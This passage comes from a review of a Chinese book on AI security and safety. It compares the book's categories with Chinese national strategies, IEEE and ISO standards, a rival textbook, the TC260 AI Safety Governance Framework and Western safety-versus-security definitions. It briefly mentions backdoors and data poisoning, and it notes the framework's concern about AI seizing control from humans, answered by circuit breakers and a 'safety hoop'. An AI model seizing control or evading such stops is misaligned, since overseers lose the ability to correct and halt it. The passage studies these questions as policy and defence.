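The references in the strategies chapter show that little of the national policy of the time concerned harm. Sixteen consecutive entries are Chinese government documents, and fourteen of them promote industry, research or education. Only the other two, the rules for road tests and for asset management, restrict what anyone may do with AI.

The central Chinese document is the State Council's AI development plan of July 2017. It aims for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also calls for initial laws and ethical norms by 2025, along with an ability to assess and control the security of AI. Fang's assessment methods and safety hoop would serve that last goal, although the publisher's description doesn't connect them with the plan.

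The list's entries for other countries differ in emphasis. The American entries begin with a Washington think tank's report on defence in 2045, and many concern the military, but they also include a research programme on explainable AI and a New York City law on automated decisions by city agencies. The European entries focus the most on law and include the EU's data protection regulation and three documents on civil liability for robots. Japan's begin with a national robot strategy from 2015. Russia has two entries, one on rearmament up to 2027 and the other its national AI strategy of October 2019, which the compiler had found within about seven weeks.

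The standards at the end of the list are closest to the book's subject. The IEEE's ethics projects form its P7000 series, where "P" marks a project still in progress. The series starts with a method for dealing with ethical concerns while engineers design a system, then covers narrower matters such as children's data, facial analysis and machines that imitate empathy. P7009, on "fail-safe design" for autonomous systems, is the most similar to the safety hoop. A fail-safe machine goes into a harmless state when something breaks, which answers the objection that stopping can itself be dangerous, provided the designers have worked out what that state is.

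The ISO and IEC drafts deal more with measurement. One covers the robustness of neural networks, another covers checking that robustness with formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, and a third covers testing AI-based systems. All were still proposals or drafts in December 2019, so this group included no finished international standard for certifying an actant.

The Chinese technical standards in the list were finished but narrower. Four define vocabulary for subjects such as expert systems and speech recognition, and three cover the recognition of irises, fingerprints and other bodily features. None covers machines that act, so a proposal for a safety hoop addressed a gap for Chinese readers in 2020.

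### What the closing chapter expects

The closing chapter's abstract makes only one forecast, that AI security "will receive increasing attention" as the technology develops. This was a safe prediction in 2020, and it had come true by 2025.

Gu and Fang ask whether advances in information technology will bring a "perfect solution" to the problems of AI security, but for AI safety they ask only how to "prevent and control" the threats. The difference may be an accident of translation, since 防控 ("prevent and control") is a stock phrase in Chinese official writing. If they meant it, it fits the rest of the scheme, because an engineer can at least hope to find and repair every flaw inside a system, but a machine that can act can always do some harm, so the practical aim is to limit that harm.

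## Teaching, citations and later Chinese policy

### Courses and degrees

The book came out in 2020, while Chinese universities were setting up degrees in which lecturers might assign it. In 2015 the authorities made cyberspace security a "first-level discipline", the same rank as computer science. In April 2018 the Ministry of Education published a plan for AI in universities, and by July twenty-six universities had signed a joint proposal for AI majors. The ministry added AI to its list of degree subjects late that year, and many universities took their first AI students in 2019, according to Wu, Wang and Shi (2026) in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*.

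The reference list on national strategies in *人工智能安全* includes the ministry's plan twice and the universities' proposal once. If the list is from Fang's book, its writers were keeping track of the new degrees, but perhaps only as part of national policy.

No known syllabus or reading list assigns either edition. Fang and his co-authors could easily teach from the book through their posts at Guangzhou University and the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, but those posts aren't evidence that they do. It is also unclear whether the Chinese edition belongs to a textbook series or has won a prize. A course titled 人工智能安全 doesn't necessarily use the book, because the phrase is also the ordinary Chinese name for the field, which is enough to explain why it appears in the title of lecture slides from Zhejiang University.

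The whole book would be awkward to fit into one degree because its topics span several fields. Intrusion detection belongs with cyberspace security, adversarial examples with machine learning, and injuries to bystanders with safety engineering. Wu and colleagues report that China's guide to graduate disciplines put the security and safety of intelligent systems under safety engineering in January 2024, but no undergraduate major resembles it. A lecturer would probably find it easier to assign single chapters.

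### Citations and reviews

At least three later works cite the 2020 book. Fang co-wrote two of them, the 2021 articles on AI in cyber defence and cyber attack. The third is the later hardcover with the same title, *人工智能安全(精装版)*. Its reference list has 81 entries, with Fang's book second and his 2020 talk sixth.

The hardcover's reference list isn't alphabetical, so it probably follows the order in which the text cites each work. Fang's book is second, after the 2018 white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Its position would then reflect an early citation, perhaps to define the subject, rather than its importance. Later entries include several Western works on keeping AI under control, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. It isn't clear who wrote the hardcover, and Fang or a colleague might have contributed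 to it, so even this citation may not be independent of him.

Three is a minimum, because total citation counts for the two editions are unconfirmed and a Chinese book can have many citations in journals that English-language indexes don't cover.

No review of the 2025 English volume is known, though one may exist. It is only sixteen months old, and academic journals often take longer than that to review a specialist book. The Harbin Institute of Technology's research database lists the chapters by Gu and colleagues and by Gu and Fang as peer-reviewed, but this means that specialists checked them before publication and does not show what readers thought.

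### A rival textbook

*Artificial Intelligence Data and Model Safety* (Jiang, Ma and Wu, 2025), the nearest competitor to the English volume, came out within a month of it. It was written for graduate students in computer science, AI and software engineering. All three authors work at Fudan University.

Seven of the Fudan book's eleven chapters deal with attacks and defences. There is one on attacks through data, one on defending data, two each on adversarial examples and backdoors, and one on model extraction. Gu and colleagues have twenty pages for all of these topics plus software frameworks and operation. The Fudan book also has a chapter on the basics of machine learning, which students need to understand the mathematics of an attack. It looks like the better choice for a course in which students build attacks and try to stop them.

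But its table of contents lists no chapter on defending networks with AI, national strategies, ethics or machines that act in the world. Someone training to write rules for AI would find more of the relevant subjects in Fang's volume, even if it treats each one briefly.

The two books also use the terms "safety" and "security" differently. Jiang, Ma and Wu use "Safety" in their title but "Data Security" and "Model Security" in their chapter headings, and the attacks in those chapters all fall under what Fang's volume calls AI security. Despite its title, their book would probably not help a reader who wants to learn how to stop a robot from hurting people.

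### The 2018 white paper

The academy's September 2018 white paper was an obvious model for organizing the subject in 2020. It has three dimensions, which DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) translates as security risks, security applications and security management.

The white paper's "applications" resemble Fang's AI for security in that both use AI as a tool, but they cover a wider range. Besides intrusion and malware detection, they include financial risk control, public opinion monitoring and the censorship of online content. A passage on censorship in Fang's chapter would therefore not have been unusual.

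The white paper classes flaws in learning frameworks, biased training data, unemployment and military dangers all as "security risks". Fang's scheme separates weaknesses inside a system, such as the first two, from harm outside it, such as physical injury, which the white paper mentions alongside unemployment. Under "management", the white paper covers laws, standards, assessment and training. None of Fang's three parts corresponds to this category, although separate chapters of his book cover some of these matters.

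The strategies list in *人工智能安全* cites the white paper. If the list is from Fang's book, one of the book's writers had access to the white paper before the book was published, but the citation doesn't show that Fang took his categories from it.

Similar categories are weak evidence of influence. Wu and colleagues sort the field into problems in AI systems themselves, uses of AI to improve security and safety, and new problems that arise from AI and its applications. This is very close to Fang's division, but none of their 44 references is to Fang. They may have picked it up indirectly, but anyone who asks how AI relates to *anquan* could arrive at similar categories independently.

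### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The same caution applies to the government's later categories. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its application.

TC260's inherent risks largely match Fang's five layers. Both have a heading for data. Fang's algorithm and model layers correspond to a single TC260 heading, "models and algorithms", which includes adversarial attacks, theft, backdoors and hallucination. Software frameworks come under "AI systems", where TC260 warns of flaws in toolkits and programming interfaces. That heading also covers computing infrastructure and the supply of chips, neither of which appears in the names of Fang's layers. TC260 lists chip supply because other countries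 might cut it off with export restrictions. It has no separate heading for operation.

Application risks include leaked business secrets, self-driving cars and "cognitive warfare". They also include using AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords and send phishing emails. Such attacks are hard to place in Fang's division, but they fit easily into TC260's second class, which covers any risk that comes from how people use the technology.

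Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 15 September 2025, separates inherent, application and derivative risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the derivative class as new. This class covers the effects of large-scale AI use, such as lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies, amplified bias and threats to education.

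The word "derivative" can mislead readers comparing the official list with Fang's book. Other Chinese writers use "derivative security" for what Fang calls AI safety, which includes injuries from self-driving cars. Version 1.0 treats those injuries as application risks, and the derivative class in version 2.0 concerns society at large. The official three-part list therefore resembles Fang's but divides the subject differently. It omits AI as a defensive tool, which isn't a risk, and splits harm to the outside world between two classes.

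The official position on loss of control has moved closer to the concern behind Fang's safety hoop. Version 1.0 lists the possibility of AI seizing control from humans last among the ethical risks, and the emergency controls it proposes under that heading are for systems in key sectors. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, version 2.0 has an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI that begins with human control and recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

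The framework's circuit breaker, which people can trip, is much the same idea as Fang's hoop, which people can tighten. CNCERT-CC, the emergency response centre that Fang once directed, was one of the two bodies that released version 2.0. But he had left long before, and Sheehan and Singer don't mention him or the book in their account of who produced the framework. Engineers have been fitting emergency stops to machines for generations, so the drafters could have thought of a circuit breaker without Fang's book.

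Version 2.0 also grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, by how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. None of these criteria requires a physical body, so a regulator could grade an email assistant as well as a delivery robot. The scheme is quite general, and Sheehan and Singer report that its drafters want each industry's regulators to adapt it.

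The framework isn't binding, but parts of it may become so. Four months after releasing version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risk. Control of political content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer don't expect that to change.

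### Intent or location

English-language researchers don't all use "safety" and "security" in the same way either. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety issue. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose distinguishing the two terms by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

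They explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the numbers differ, noise has corrupted the message. A checksum doesn't stop an attacker, who can change the message and attach a new checksum to match. To stop the attacker, the sender has to mix a secret key into the calculation, which takes more work.

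Fang's book divides problems into those inside the system and those outside it. The table applies each scheme to some simple cases that are not from the book.

| Case | Fang's English volume | Framework 1.0 | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker poisons the training data | AI security | Inherent risk | Security |
| The training data is lopsided by accident | AI security | Inherent risk | Safety |
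| A car's model makes a mistake and the car injures someone | AI security (the flaw), AI safety (the injury) | Application risk | Safety |
| A hacker takes over the car's model and crashes the car | AI security (the flaw), AI safety (the crash) | Application risk | Security failure that causes a safety failure |
| A criminal uses a working model to write phishing emails | Unclear | Application risk | Unclear |

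The two schemes differ most clearly on the second case. Lin and colleagues class it as a safety problem because nobody meant any harm, while Fang's volume classes it as AI security. The schemes differ in the same way on an ordinary software bug, which the American paper lists among safety risks until somebody exploits it. They come close to matching on the hacked car, because Lin and colleagues also recognise that a security breach can lead to a safety failure.

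The phishing case fits neither the paper's definition of safety, because the harm is deliberate, nor its definition of security, because nobody has attacked the model. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse often falls where the two fields overlap. Their scheme also leaves out the use of AI to defend networks, which Fang's book covers in a full chapter.

Whether a data problem is accidental or deliberate matters most when someone is choosing a defence. Counting daytime and night-time images will reveal an accidental imbalance, but an attacker who knows about the count can poison the images without changing it. An engineer who treats both as "data" problems and uses the same check for both will miss the attack.

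Location is more useful when something has just gone wrong. If a batch of training images turns out to have the wrong labels, an engineer knows at once that the fault is in the data and can start removing the batch, but it may take months to find out whether a tired worker or a saboteur mislabelled the images.
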